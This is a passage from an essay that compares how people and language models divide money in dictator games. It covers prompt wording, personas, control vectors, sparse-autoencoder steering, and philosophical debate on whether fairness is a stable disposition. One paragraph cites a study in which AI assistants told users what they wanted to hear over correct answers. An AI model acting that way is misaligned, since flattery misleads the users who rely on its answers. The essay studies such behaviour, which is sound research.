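Unlike Cook and colleagues, Ma checked whether the models understood the payoffs. After each decision, the model had to state how much each player would end up with, and Ma analysed only the trials with correct figures. Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o got about 96% right, so the excluded answers can hardly explain why these two models transferred less. Qwen 2.5 7B got only about 5% right, so its result is based on 535 of 10,000 answers.

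In models, as in people, the average transfer can be smaller even if preferences are fixed. A later experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, reported in *Computational Basis of LLM’s Decision Making in Social Simulation* (Ma, 2025), is more informative. Each player had $20, and the dictator had another $20 to divide. The dictator could give up to $20 and, in one version, also take up to $20.

Of 1,000 answers, 571 passed the check. In 65% of these, the model gave $10, which left both players with $30. In the other 35%, it gave nothing. It never took money, but its odds of giving were about 2.9 times as high when taking was not allowed. If both versions produced the same number of valid answers, the model gave money in about 77% of valid answers without the taking option and 53% with it.

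So the model more often gave nothing because of options it never used. A fixed ranking of final payoffs, even one with several peaks, cannot explain this.

The result is less clear-cut than it looks, however, because 43% of the answers failed the check. Payoffs are easier to work out when no money changes hands. If the taking version made the payoffs from a $10 gift harder to calculate, the check would have removed more gifts from that version and made the model appear less generous than it was.

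Both experiments also used only one set of instructions for each version, so even 10,000 answers per model cannot rule out an effect of wording. Ma's regressions in the larger experiment adjust for the kinds of words the models used to explain their decisions. If the taking option changed those explanations, the adjustment may have hidden or distorted part of the option's effect.

### Knowing what people do

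Models may also give less when taking is possible because they have learned that people give less in that case. In *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024) tested how well GPT-4, then one of the most advanced models, could predict people's choices in dictator games. They collected the instructions of 108 games from 38 articles. For each game, they asked GPT-4 to imagine 1,000 people in the country of the experiment and predict how many would choose each option.

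For the 94 ordinary games, GPT-4 predicted that people would give 42.4% on average, but they gave 30.6%. It predicted that too many people would give everything and too few would give nothing.

Eight of the games let dictators take money as well as give it. GPT-4 correctly predicted less giving in these, with 55.5% of people giving something, compared with 77.4% in the ordinary games. It also predicted far fewer even splits. But it predicted an average transfer of 17.6%, while the actual average was −16.7%, meaning that dictators took more than they gave.

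The last six games came from Capraro and Vanzo's experiment and differ only in the verb. GPT-4 correctly predicted that people would be most generous when the selfish option was to "steal", but it predicted 55% generous choices when the actual figure was 29.5%. It did not predict that "boost" would make people especially selfish. For that verb it predicted 36.8% generous choices, more than seven times the actual 5%.

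A model that can predict how people will behave may not behave that way itself. Similarly, an economist who knows List's results can predict that fewer people will give when they can also take money from the other player, and still give half herself. GPT-4's training data may also have included some of these experiments. Its predictions were about as accurate for articles that appeared before 2021 as for later ones, with no significant difference, but it may still have learned the general findings in training.

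In Ma's experiments, it is harder to tell a model's own choice from its prediction of a person's choice. The models in the larger study had to act as a person with a certain age, job, income and personality type, and Llama 3.1 8B had to act as a man or woman of a certain age. When such a model gives less because it has the option to take, it may be predicting what that person would do. Ma also asked the eleven models to predict people's choices directly. The results closely resembled those of the first task, as we would expect if the models treated the two tasks as much the same.

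### What nobody seems to have tested

There seems to be no published experiment in which a language model divides money that one of the players has earned. Nor does anybody seem to have given a model Capraro and Vanzo's six verbs and asked it to make the choice itself. That test would be interesting because the game has only two options, neither of them an even split, so a model that usually splits money evenly would have to favour one of the players.

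A proper comparison with people could start from List's four versions, in which the dictator has $10 and the recipient $5. The model should play without a persona, and the instructions should not mention rejection or say what the dictator wants to achieve.

Each version needs many wordings, ideally written by several people. Tak and colleagues already used several equivalent wordings for each of eleven sums of money. Every wording should appear in all four versions, with only the necessary changes, so that researchers can compare the versions within each wording.

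Suppose there are 50 wordings and 20 answers to each in every version. That makes 4,000 answers per model. If the effect of a taking option on the share of gifts differs between wordings with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the standard error of the average effect is at most

√(20²/50 + 2 × 50²/1,000) ≈ 3.6 points

A yes-or-no answer has a standard deviation of at most 50 percentage points. Effects as large as those in List's experiment (36 and 61 points) would be easy to detect, and so would effects a quarter as large.

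To check that the model understands the rules, researchers should also ask it what both players would end up with after a certain transfer, whether the recipient can do anything about it, and which transfer would earn the dictator the most money. It is best to ask these questions in separate conversations, so that they don't influence the decision. Researchers should report the results for all answers as well as for only the wordings that the model understood.

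The table shows what the explanations of human behaviour would predict if they also applied to models.

| Explanation | Effect of adding taking options | Effect of earning the money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed preferences with a single peak | Equally many gifts, but some answers change from nothing to taking | None |
| Doing what the task seems to be about | Fewer gifts as soon as taking $1 is possible, if the task no longer seems to be about giving | Depends on what the task now seems to be about |
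| Comparing with the worst option | A gift of $2.50 becomes $2, then $0 | None |
| Showing others that one is not selfish | Fewer gifts, but a smaller change if the prompt says that nobody will see the answer | None if an even split still counts as fair |
| Dislike of taking | Equally many gifts and little taking | Less taking, if taking earned money feels worse |
| Moral reference points | Smaller transfers each time the range grows | Unclear, since both players earned their money |
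| Norms | Whatever ratings collected beforehand predict | Whatever those ratings predict |

The third row assumes that the dictator always chooses the same position on the list. Halfway between $0 and $5 is $2.50, halfway between −$1 and $5 is $2, and halfway between −$5 and $5 is $0.

A model might also transfer $2.50 in all four versions. With List's amounts, this result would be ambiguous, because $2.50 is half of the largest possible gift and also leaves both players with $7.50. Some of the prompts should therefore use other amounts. If the dictator has $12, the recipient has $4 and the largest gift is $6, then a model that gives half of the maximum transfers $3, while one that equalises payoffs transfers $4. Unfamiliar amounts may also make a model less likely to recognise List's experiment.

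The model could rate, in separate conversations, how appropriate each transfer is. As with people, researchers should publish the predictions from these ratings before collecting any choices.

Earned money is harder to test with models than it was for List with people, because a prompt saying that the players earned their money tests only how the model reacts to that statement. The model could instead do some real work first, such as sorting a long list of letters, and receive an amount that depends on the result. Comparing the two versions would show whether doing the work has any effect beyond reading about it. A version in which only the recipient has worked would also be useful, because people gave away much more in that case than they did from a windfall, while a model that just gives less whenever a prompt mentions earnings would not give more.

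## Why do models' divisions change with the prompt?

A model may offer half of the money in a dictator game and nothing when the same payoffs appear in a currency trade. Several causes are plausible, and more than one may affect the same answer. Most of the evidence comes from the explanations models write and from their answers to other prompts, but two teams have also changed a model's internal activity directly.

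### Remembering the experiments

The training text of language models includes a lot of economics. A model that recognises the dictator game may repeat what it has learned about the game, but may not do so when the game is disguised as a story.

Cook and colleagues found signs of this when they asked models for explanations, which often mentioned fairness and research on the ultimatum game. Many models also immediately recognised a standard economic problem about when to accept a job offer. The researchers also use the explanations for the disguised games as evidence that disguises make models less likely to draw on this research.

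But a model that recognises the game can still justify different offers, because the research contains both the prediction that a selfish dictator gives nothing and the finding that people give about 28%. Phi 4 and Gemma 3 both referred to this research. Phi 4 usually offered about half and defended this as closer to human behaviour than the most profitable offer, while Gemma 3 used the research to justify offering almost nothing.

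Models don't simply reproduce published results either. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) gave four models six dictator games from a well-known 2002 paper by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin. The 2002 paper is almost certainly in the models' training data, but they chose quite differently from its participants. Llama 3 70B was more selfish than the other three, which tended to choose the division with the largest total.

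In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve models and found that none had average giving within five percentage points of the human 28%. But a model could recall the human results inaccurately. GPT-4 overestimated how much people give, so it would give more than they do if it copied its own estimate.

A better test is to change the payoffs so that the remembered answer is no longer the profitable one. Bin Tareaf did this with the ultimatum game. In the altered version, a responder who rejects an offer gets 40 of the 100 points instead of nothing, so she should reject anything below 40. The models reacted in very different ways:

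- R1-Distill, the only model of the twelve with special training in reasoning, rejected offers of 10 to 37 points more than 95% of the time and accepted offers of 40 or more.
- Qwen3 32B rejected offers of up to 30 points but accepted 33 and 37. People tend to reject offers below about a third in the ordinary game, so this model may have applied a remembered rule.
- Qwen3 8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when it could have had 40.

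Recall is therefore a good explanation for some models and a poor one for others.

### Answers that people approve of

Companies train chatbots partly on human ratings. People compare answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds they prefer. If raters prefer fair answers to greedy ones, models may learn to divide money evenly.

Cook and colleagues cite two studies of similar effects. In one, GPT-4 described itself as more outgoing and emotionally stable when the context suggested that someone might judge its answers. In the other, five AI assistants tended to tell users what they wanted to hear, and human raters sometimes preferred these answers to correct ones.

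Approval could also explain why the story matters. Keeping a whole shared pot looks greedy, but few people would object to a trader who charges the market price. A model that gives the answers people approve of should therefore split the pot equally but charge the full market price as a trader. This is similar to the norm-based explanation of human giving, except that the model learns the norms from ratings.

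However, Gemma 3 gave nothing in the ordinary game, even though its answer included the caveat that others might not consider this fair. Raters may also approve of a clever analysis of the incentives, so training on ratings may not always favour an even split.

The obvious test is to compare a model before and after this part of its training. If the training causes the even splits, the earlier version should make fewer of them, and if it also causes the reaction to the trading story, that version should react less to the story. Cook and colleagues didn't make this comparison.

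### Whose money is it, and for whom does the model act?

A person in a laboratory knows that she will keep whatever she doesn't give away. But prompts often leave it unclear whether the money a model "keeps" goes to the model itself, an imaginary person or the user.

A model might have good reason to divide money differently when a prompt suggests that it is acting for somebody else. Someone who gives half of her own windfall to a stranger is generous, but a financial adviser who does this with a client's savings is doing her job badly.

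People judge a division differently when a model makes it on someone's behalf. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 1,153 people, chosen to represent the UK population, to rate every way of dividing £10 in whole pounds. Some read that a person made the decision, and others read that the person had delegated it to a language model. The researchers used Krupka and Weber's method and scale, which runs from −1 to 1.

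An even split got the highest average rating in both versions. But eight of the eleven divisions got significantly lower ratings when a model made them. The table shows some of the differences.

| Amount given | Model's rating compared with a person's |
| --- | --- |
| £0 | 0.10 lower |
| £2 | 0.17 lower |
| £4 | 0.21 lower |
| £5 | 0.20 lower |
| £6 | 0.12 lower |
| £8 | 0.06 lower (not significant) |
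| £10 | 0.07 higher (not significant) |

Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people expect more equitable offers from a model, but the ratings only partly support this. Small gifts lost more approval than large ones when a model rather than a person made the choice, but the even split lost about twice as much as keeping everything. In Krupka and Weber's formula, only the difference between two ratings affects a choice. The advantage of an even split over keeping everything was about 0.10 smaller for a model, so by this formula a model has slightly less reason to split evenly. Some of the drop in approval may reflect a dislike of leaving such decisions to a machine.

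In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it is to reject various offers in the ultimatum game. They considered it more appropriate to reject an offer of more than half if a model had made it on someone's behalf than if a person had made it herself. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people think a model shouldn't be too generous at the expense of the person it represents.

These are judgements about models, so they don't show how a model decides. But if models learn from people's approval, what people approve of may depend on whom the model is acting for.

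### Playing a character

Cook and colleagues also gave models 60 invented characters, or personas, from a dataset designed to resemble the US population. One was Kayla, a warm but sometimes competitive 54-year-old secretary. The researchers collected about 25,000 answers from each of seven models.

The choice of character explained about 65% of the variation in offers for Gemma 3 but less than 6% for each of the other models. (The paper's text gives 69%, but the published regression gives 65%.) Gemma 3's average offer also differed by about 19 percentage points depending on whether the description was in the system prompt or the user prompt.

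These percentages measure how much the characters differ from one another, not the effect of having a character. If all 60 characters each raised a model's offer by 20 points, they would explain none of the variation. Gemma 3 offered nothing without a character but often offered something with one.

Giving a model a character can also change its explanation without changing its offer much. As an accountant named Kathleen, Mistral Small 3.1 offered 45% and wrote that this fitted her professional values. Without a character, it also offered close to half when it played Player A.

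Telling models what to care about has a much larger effect. Horton and colleagues told models to care only about fairness, only about the total payoff or only about their own payoff. With a few exceptions, the models then chose almost exactly as instructed. In Bin Tareaf's repeated prisoner's dilemma, Gemma 2 and Qwen3 8B always cooperated by default and never cooperated when given a self-interested persona.

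A job or a home town in the prompt has little effect on how most models divide money, while a stated preference almost determines the division. Some stories may act like a weak statement of preference. The trading prompt doesn't tell the model to be selfish, but traders in the training text probably care a lot about profit. Researchers could test this by replacing the trader with a charity volunteer and leaving the rest of the story unchanged.

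### Nothing to gain or lose

Small cues may have such large effects on a model's answer because the model doesn't get the money it keeps. A person who reacts to an odd phrase by giving away another $20 loses that $20. But having nothing to lose can't by itself explain why a model's answer changes, because that is equally true of every prompt.

Still, models can respond to payoffs without being paid. In the altered ultimatum game, neither R1-Distill nor Qwen3 8B was paid, but R1-Distill nearly always chose the more profitable option, while Qwen3 8B didn't respond to the difference between 10 and 40 points.

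*Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* provides more evidence that reasoning can make models less sensitive to wording. It covers seven economic tasks, including the dictator game. The researchers fitted a simple rule to a model's choices under some wordings and used it to predict the model's choices under another. These predictions were often worse than those of a rule fitted directly to the new wording. The rules transferred better to new wordings for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, than for the other models. Telling models to reason step by step also helped on average, but not in every case.

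### Building and adding a control vector

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers. Each layer takes a long list of numbers from the previous layer and changes them. These numbers are the model's internal activity. Researchers can change them while the model is running, without editing the prompt, and see whether its answer changes.

Cook and colleagues did this with control vectors. They built them in four steps:

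1. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed in only a few words. One prompt in a pair might call the model "a rationally optimizing agent" and the other "a fair and equitable agent". Both then told the same currency-trading story.
2. They ran the model on both prompts and recorded its activity at each layer.
3. They subtracted the activity for the fair prompt from the activity for the rational one. Since the prompts were otherwise the same, the difference should mostly reflect the contrast between the two descriptions.
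4. They repeated this with other pairs that expressed the same contrast in different words, so that the result would depend less on any one phrase.

The usual way to combine the pairs is to average the differences. The following example uses invented numbers and assumes that the activity at one layer consists of only two numbers.

| | Rational prompt | Fair prompt | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
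| First pair | (4, 1) | (2, 5) | (2, −4) |
| Second pair | (5, 2) | (3, 4) | (2, −2) |
| Average | | | (2, −3) |

The control vector is (2, −3). The researchers give the model a new prompt, multiply the vector by a chosen strength and add the result to the activity. If the new prompt produces (3, 4), a strength of 1 changes this to (5, 1), and a strength of −0.5 changes it to (2, 5.5). The later layers then use the changed numbers.

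Cook and colleagues built their vectors only from the trading story but also applied them to the ordinary dictator game, in which the model divides a pot with the user. Positive strengths moved offers towards zero, and negative strengths moved them towards an even split. Even Gemma 3, which normally offered nothing, moved towards an even split at extreme strengths. The shifts seem to have been smaller in the trading story, perhaps because most models already chose close to zero there.

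The transfer to another game suggests that the vectors aren't specific to currency trading. But the paired prompts contrast fairness with *rational optimisation*, so the vectors may partly control whether a model looks for the most profitable answer rather than how much it favours the other player. Cook and colleagues also don't test random vectors of the same size, so we can't tell how much any disturbance of this strength would change the offers.

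The method was less reliable in the job search problem. A vector meant to change risk tolerance changed how patiently Phi 4 acted but had no visible effect on Gemma 3.

### The features behind "generous" and "selfish"

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, first released in April 2026 and revised in October, examines one model, Llama 3.1 8B, in more detail. Its two main prompts ask the model to divide $100 and differ only in whether they call it "a generous decision maker" or "a selfish decision maker". The model gave an average of 49.1% with the "generous" prompt, 22.1% with the "selfish" prompt and 46.4% with a prompt that used neither word. Adding "selfish" therefore cut giving by more than half, while adding "generous" made little difference.

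The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find out what changed inside the model. These are separate neural networks that represent a layer's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Each feature is a direction in the activity, and many correspond to something recognisable. Some features in this study make the model more likely to write "zero", and others make "split" or "50" more likely.

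The researchers scored each feature by how far the difference between the generous and selfish activity pointed in its direction. They kept only features that scored highly, and in the same direction, for the main pair and eight variations with other sums, adjectives or phrasing. They then selected the 2,048 strongest, about one in 4,000 features.

Next, they checked which of these features were active in other tasks. They labelled 327 features "System 1" because these were relatively more active in quick judgements, such as whether a film review is positive. Another 328, labelled "System 2", were relatively more active in multi-step problems, such as arithmetic. The labels describe only when the features are active and don't mean that the model thinks like a person.

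To test whether the features affect giving, the researchers ran the model on one prompt but replaced the features' values with those recorded under the other, a method called activation patching. Replacing the 2,048 features moved giving strongly towards its level under the other prompt. Replacing only the 655 labelled features had nearly the same effect.

The System 2 features mattered most. Giving fell by 10.3 percentage points when the model had the generous prompt but the selfish values for these features. It fell by 1.0 point for the System 1 features and by 0.6 for a random set of unlabelled features of the same size. Giving differs by 27 points between the two prompts, so the System 2 features account for almost 40% of the gap.

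The researchers also combined the 655 features into a steering vector, which works like a control vector, and added it while the model read the neutral prompt. Adding it in one direction moved giving towards an even split, and adding it in the opposite direction moved giving towards zero. The vector also changed the model's choices in other games. In a trust game, the model normally sent 16.4% of its money to the other player. This rose to 43.2% with the vector and fell to 2.8% with its opposite.

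### Generosity or larger numbers?

In all the games the researchers used, a more generous or fairer answer is also a larger number. Since some of the features promote particular numbers, the vector may work partly by making the model write larger or smaller numbers.

To check whether the vector simply makes the model give larger numbers, the researchers tested it on three puzzles that have nothing to do with sharing. The vector hardly changed the answers. But the correct answers are 1, 5 and 7, and if the model already gives them a high probability, adding the vector at moderate strength may not change them. All nine pairs of prompts asked for the other player's amount. Asking how much the dictator *keeps* would be a better check, because a more generous answer would then be a smaller number.

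The vector seems to favour even splits, or larger numbers, rather than generosity. In the ultimatum game, it raised the minimum the model would accept as a responder, whereas a generous responder would accept less.

### What steering can establish

Both studies kept the prompt the same, so they show that certain changes in a model's activity cause changes in its offers. They don't show that the model has one fixed level of generosity, because the offers depend on how strong the researchers make the vector. Different strengths produce offers ranging from an even split to nothing, and a strength of zero leaves the offer that the prompt would have produced without the vector.

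Nor does a vector that works have to be the one the model normally uses. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an approximation for small changes:

change in output ≈ α · J · v

Here v is the vector, α (alpha) is its strength, and J is a table of numbers that converts changes in activity into changes in the scores of possible next words. If another vector, w, has no effect on the scores that matter (J · w = 0 for those scores), then v + w changes the answer exactly as v does. In a dictator game, perhaps ten possible answers matter, while the activity at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B consists of 4,096 numbers, so a great many vectors would produce the same offers.

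Changes that aren't directly about generosity can affect giving too, as Tak and colleagues found when they induced sadness.

Neither steering study tested whether changing the story affects offers through the direction the study found. Researchers could test this by measuring the model's activity along that direction in the ordinary dictator game and in the trading story. If the values were 2 and −1, they could add 3 along the direction in the trading story and see whether offers return to their level in the ordinary game. If offers return to that level, and changes of the same size in random directions have little effect, the story probably lowers offers through this direction. If offers don't return, the story probably lowers them in some other way, even though adding the vector can also change them.

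## Can fairness that changes this much be a stable disposition?

A disposition is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way under specifiable conditions. A glass is fragile even while it sits on a shelf, because it would break if somebody dropped it. Fairness might work the same way. A person who shares a windfall but keeps her wages may have the same tendency throughout, so changes in giving don't by themselves show that she lacks a disposition to be fair. But we have to decide which conditions the description of that disposition may include, and check that the description still predicts something.

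### Do people have broad character traits?

According to *A Response to Harman*, the philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in 1999 that people who explain an action by someone's character often overlook the situation, and that there may be no such thing as character. The view that situations explain behaviour better than character does is called situationism.

In *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, Doris (1998) begins his case for situationism with a 1972 experiment. A woman working for the experimenters dropped a folder of papers in front of people leaving a phone booth. Fourteen of the 16 people who had just found a dime in the coin return helped her, compared with only one of the 25 who hadn't.

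Even if these figures are accurate, we can't tell whether the people who were most helpful without a dime would also have been the most helpful with one, because each caller, like each of List's dictators, faced only one of the conditions.

For Doris, a person has a trait if she is much more likely than chance to show the matching behaviour in a wide variety of situations, including some that make it difficult. In *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of his 2002 book *Lack of Character*, he adds that behaviour is good evidence of a trait mainly when most people would have acted differently. By this standard, giving in the ordinary game in Botswana is weak evidence of a trait because nearly everyone gave, while giving in List's $5 taking game is stronger evidence because few dictators did.

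Doris accepts that people have stable "local" traits, but he thinks these may be extremely narrow. For example, a person might always help after finding a dime and never help otherwise. He denies that such traits usually combine into traits as broad as compassion or honesty.

*Errors about errors* (2002) accepts the data but argues that the experimental situations are poor tests of a trait. In the dictator game, for example, a dictator who keeps money she has earned may be following her own idea of fairness, in which case an experimenter who counts this as unfair has misjudged her.

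This defence can go too far, though. Doris criticises the psychologist Gordon Allport for writing that even habits that conflict with a trait don't prove that the person lacks it. If conflicting habits aren't evidence against a trait, it is hard to see what would be.

### Personality as a pattern of reactions

Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, agree that people behave very differently in different situations, but they regard the pattern of these differences as part of personality. In their view, personality includes stable rules of the form "if this situation, then that response".

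Their evidence comes from a six-week summer camp, where observers watched children aged 7 to 13 for an average of 167 hours each. They recorded, for example, how often a child was verbally aggressive in five situations: when another child teased or approached them, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them. The researchers then compared each child with the average for each situation, which removes effects common to all the children, such as a general tendency to be more aggressive when teased.

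One child's pattern of aggression was similar in two sets of observations, with a correlation of 0.89. This child was much more aggressive than others when an adult gave a warning, but less aggressive than average when another child was friendly. For a second child, the correlation was 0.49. If only noise remained, a child's patterns in the two sets would not resemble each other.

Two examples are weak evidence because, with only five situations, unrelated patterns would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.49 about 40% of the time. The better test is whether the average correlation over all the children is above zero. Mischel and Shoda conclude from the whole study that such patterns are stable.

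In dictator games, a stable pattern might mean that someone always gives more than others in the ordinary game but also takes more than others when the game allows taking. Her ranking would change between the two games, but in the same way every time.

Mischel and Shoda, like Doris, accept that people react to particular situations in stable ways. They differ from him mainly in how broadly those situations can be defined. Mischel and Shoda define them by psychological features, such as criticism, so a child's reaction to criticism at camp may help predict that child's reaction to it at school. Doris expects that even a trivial detail can change how someone reacts. In dictator games, the situation could be as broad as any game in which the recipient earned the money, or as narrow as one exact set of instructions.

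### Preferences formed on the spot

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference only when asked for one, so the way of asking affects the answer. For example, many people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second bet.

Few people have ever divided free money with an anonymous stranger, so dictators may well construct their preferences too. But a dictator can construct her answer the same way every time, perhaps by considering what others would find appropriate, in which case her method is stable even though her answers vary.

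The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri thinks that people prefer to follow a norm if they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others think they should. This conditional preference can last for years while their beliefs about others change from one situation to the next.

Krupka and Weber's formula includes how appropriate people consider an action, but not how many people do it. If Bicchieri is right, telling dictators that most people keep the money should reduce giving even if everybody still considers keeping it inappropriate.

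### The last apple

The economist Amartya Sen argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that we can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent without knowing her goals, values or norms. Bossert and Suzumura discuss his best-known example in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (2008). A dinner guest can take the last apple from a fruit basket or take nothing. She takes nothing to be polite, but she would have taken an apple if there had been two.

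A guest who takes an apple when there are two, but not when the same apple is the only one, breaks the consistency requirement that dictators also seem to break. Yet she follows the same rule both times, which is to take an apple unless it is the last.

Bossert and Suzumura turn this into a general theory. They represent a norm as a list of forbidden choices, each consisting of an option and the set of options it belongs to, such as "the apple, when there is only one". The person has a fixed ranking of the options and picks the best one that the norm allows.

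A similar rule can produce some of the results from dictator games. Suppose a dictator wants as much money as possible but never chooses the most selfish option, and transfers come in steps of 1 pula. In the ordinary game, she gives 1 pula. If she can also take 1 pula, she transfers nothing, and if she can take up to 10, she takes 9.

This could explain why some dictators in Botswana apparently switched from giving to doing nothing when they could take 1 pula. It can't explain why the most common gift there was half of the extra money, so at most some dictators followed this rule.

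In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. She would like tea as much as before, but the offer of cocaine would change her opinion of the host. Dictators may likewise treat the option to take money as a clue to whose money it is, although the Danish experiment suggests that this isn't the main reason they give less.

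### When any behaviour counts as stable

Adding norms can make any behaviour look consistent. Bossert and Suzumura require only that a norm allow at least one option in each situation, so a norm could forbid everything except what a person chose, and her choices would always fit the theory. Bossert and Suzumura don't recommend such norms, but their theory allows them.

*Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) provides a way to measure this problem. In its framework, a person can have several rankings and use different ones for different sets of options. For example, a diner chooses chicken when the menu has only chicken and steak, but steak when it also has frog's legs. Two rankings can explain this, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. Perhaps the diner trusts a restaurant to cook a good steak only if it also serves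 frog's legs.

An explanation of someone's choices tells us less if it needs more rankings. Kalai and his co-authors prove that N − 1 rankings can always explain someone's choices from every subset of N options, and that, as N grows, almost all possible patterns of choice need that many. Explaining someone's choices among many options with only two or three rankings is therefore informative, because haphazard choices would almost never fit so few.

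Dictator-game experiments usually include only a few sets of options. List's windfall games had three, so three rankings, one for each set, could explain anything a dictator might do in them. An explanation is informative only if it covers more situations than it has separate conditions.

But the number of rankings isn't a perfect measure of simplicity. A dictator who always picks the second most selfish option follows a very simple rule. If we offered her every possible selection from the 11 amounts in List's ordinary game, we would still need four rankings to explain her choices. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for what the options mean to the person choosing.

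A simple, predictable pattern may also have nothing to do with fairness. We could describe GPT-5's choices in Polachek and colleagues' experiment as a disposition to give almost half of very small and very large sums and a smaller share of those in between. That description might predict how much of 500 rupees GPT-5 would give. But we shouldn't call the disposition fairness without a reason the recipient deserves a smaller share of a medium-sized sum.

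### Four tests of stable fairness

I suggest four tests for whether someone has a stable disposition to be fair:

- **Rewording:** Changes in wording that are morally irrelevant don't change the division.
- **Relevant facts:** The division changes in an orderly way when a relevant fact changes, such as who earned the money.
- **Individual differences:** Those who give more than others continue to do so over time and across settings.
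- **Prediction:** A description based on some settings predicts what happens in new ones.

A dictator who ignores everything would pass the rewording test, so she also has to respond to relevant facts. Requiring predictions of new choices guards against adding conditions after seeing the results.

Lasting individual differences are good evidence of a disposition but aren't necessary for one, since, as Doris points out, everyone in a population could have the same trait.

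To use these tests, we need to decide which changes are relevant. The table shows how I would classify the main ones.

| Change | Class | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the game, paraphrases, "BTC" or "Bitcoin", answer format | Irrelevant | Nobody's claim to the money changes |
| Whether anyone can see the choice | Irrelevant | It affects the dictator's reputation but not what is fair |
| Who earned the money | Relevant | Work can give someone a claim to the money |
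| How much the recipient needs the money | Relevant | The same gift does more good |
| Advising a player or being one | Relevant | An adviser has a duty to the person she advises |
| A currency trade or a shared pot | Relevant | The trader owns the currency, and the buyer gets full value even without a discount |
| Adding taking options | Disputed | A gift has the same result as before, but doing nothing may be more considerate if one could have taken money |
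| A take frame | Disputed | Holding the money first may not give anyone a real claim to it |
| "Steal" or "boost" | Disputed | "Steal" implies that the money belongs to the other person |
| The size of the sum | Disputed | Giving the same share costs more, but neither person's claim changes |

Someone who thinks that only final payoffs matter would disagree with this table, because they would consider who earned the money irrelevant. I count the difference between an adviser and a player as relevant for a reason similar to Sen's. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), he argues that preferences may depend on how a choice comes about, including who makes it.

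Researchers should decide which changes are relevant before they see the results. If they call a change relevant only after it has affected people's choices, nobody can fail the rewording test. They could ask people who don't know the results whether each change *ought* to matter, much as Krupka and Weber asked raters about appropriateness.

### How people do on the tests

People do fairly well on the rewording test if only the name of the game changes, but less well if we also count take frames as irrelevant. Anonymity is a bigger problem for the idea that fairness is a stable disposition, because it greatly reduces giving without changing what would be fair. Much of what looks like fairness is therefore probably concern about what others think.

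Dictators respond strongly to relevant facts, especially who earned the money, but not always impartially. In Kyoto, only dictators who hadn't worked themselves rewarded the recipients' work.

There is modest evidence that individual differences last. In the Vietnamese village, the correlations between years were at most 0.37. We know even less about whether adults who are more generous than others remain so when they can take money.

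Predictions have had mixed success. Krupka and Weber's ratings predicted the changes between versions of List's game better than they predicted the overall level of fairness. Dictator games predict people's good deeds on average better than they predict individual good deeds.

I think people share some conditional rules about fairness and differ modestly in how closely they follow them. This falls short of the robust trait Doris has in mind, because most people stop giving when they can also take. But it is more than a collection of separate reactions, since the same rule about earnings seems to apply in many experiments.

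Mark Alfano agrees that most people don't have robust traits, but thinks there is still a good reason to attribute virtues to them. Adults become more generous if people tell them they are generous, so calling someone generous can make it true. On this view, a person's generosity depends partly on the people around them, and it may fade if those people stop treating them as generous.

### What counts as one model?

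A language model's behaviour also depends on its surroundings, but it is less clear than with a person what counts as the individual. It could be the weights, the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model responds to any text. It could also be the weights together with a system prompt, or a character the model adopts.

Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude from their experiments that the tendency to follow a default belongs to a model and a prompt together, not to the model alone. This is useful to anyone who tests AI products, because the same model may behave differently in another product. But if each pairing of model and prompt counts as a separate individual, no individual can ever react differently to two prompts, and stability would be guaranteed by definition.

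If the individual is the weights, a model has a different kind of stability almost automatically, because the same weights give practically the same probabilities for each answer to the same prompt, today and next year. A model would therefore easily pass the test that Mischel and Shoda used at the summer camp, where they compared a child's reactions in two sets of observations. Passing that test is informative for a child because a child's mood and circumstances change. We need to know instead whether a model reacts the same way to different prompts that describe the same situation.

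For a chatbot that is already in use, it is often best to attribute a disposition to the weights and system prompt together, because the company can keep the system prompt the same while users phrase their requests in many ways. To support a claim about the weights alone, researchers also have to vary the system prompt.

Stability is harder to test in a character that a model adopts. If a model playing a generous secretary suddenly keeps all the money, either the character isn't stable or the model is portraying her badly.

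Researchers also need to decide what counts as an individual before they test for individual differences. A hundred answers from one model are not a sample from a population. Sixty characters played by one model are not equivalent to 60 people either, because the model may play them all in much the same way. Different models are better treated as separate individuals, but those with the same developer or similar training data may resemble each other.

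### Steerable preferences or unreliable answers?

Cook and colleagues argue that models have structured preferences that researchers can measure and steer. The size of the pot hardly affected the models' offers, and the estimated preferences explained most of their choices with little randomness. Changes in context also tended to move offers in a consistent direction.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) are much more sceptical about whether tests of this kind reveal a model's values. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, they tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large on questions and tasks about cultural values.

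In one experiment, the models answered 180 questions from international opinion surveys. The researchers changed only the order of the possible answers, or whether the model had to reply with a number or the full text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the countries in the surveys. Neither change alters a question's meaning, so the models failed the rewording test.

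Another experiment changed the available options. Mazeika and others had found that GPT-4o seems to value human lives differently depending on the country, but their tests always made it choose between two outcomes. Khan and colleagues had it compare 11 countries in pairs, with or without the option to answer that it had no preference. Without that option, GPT-4o again seemed to value people from some countries more than people from others, but when the option was available, it chose that option in every comparison.

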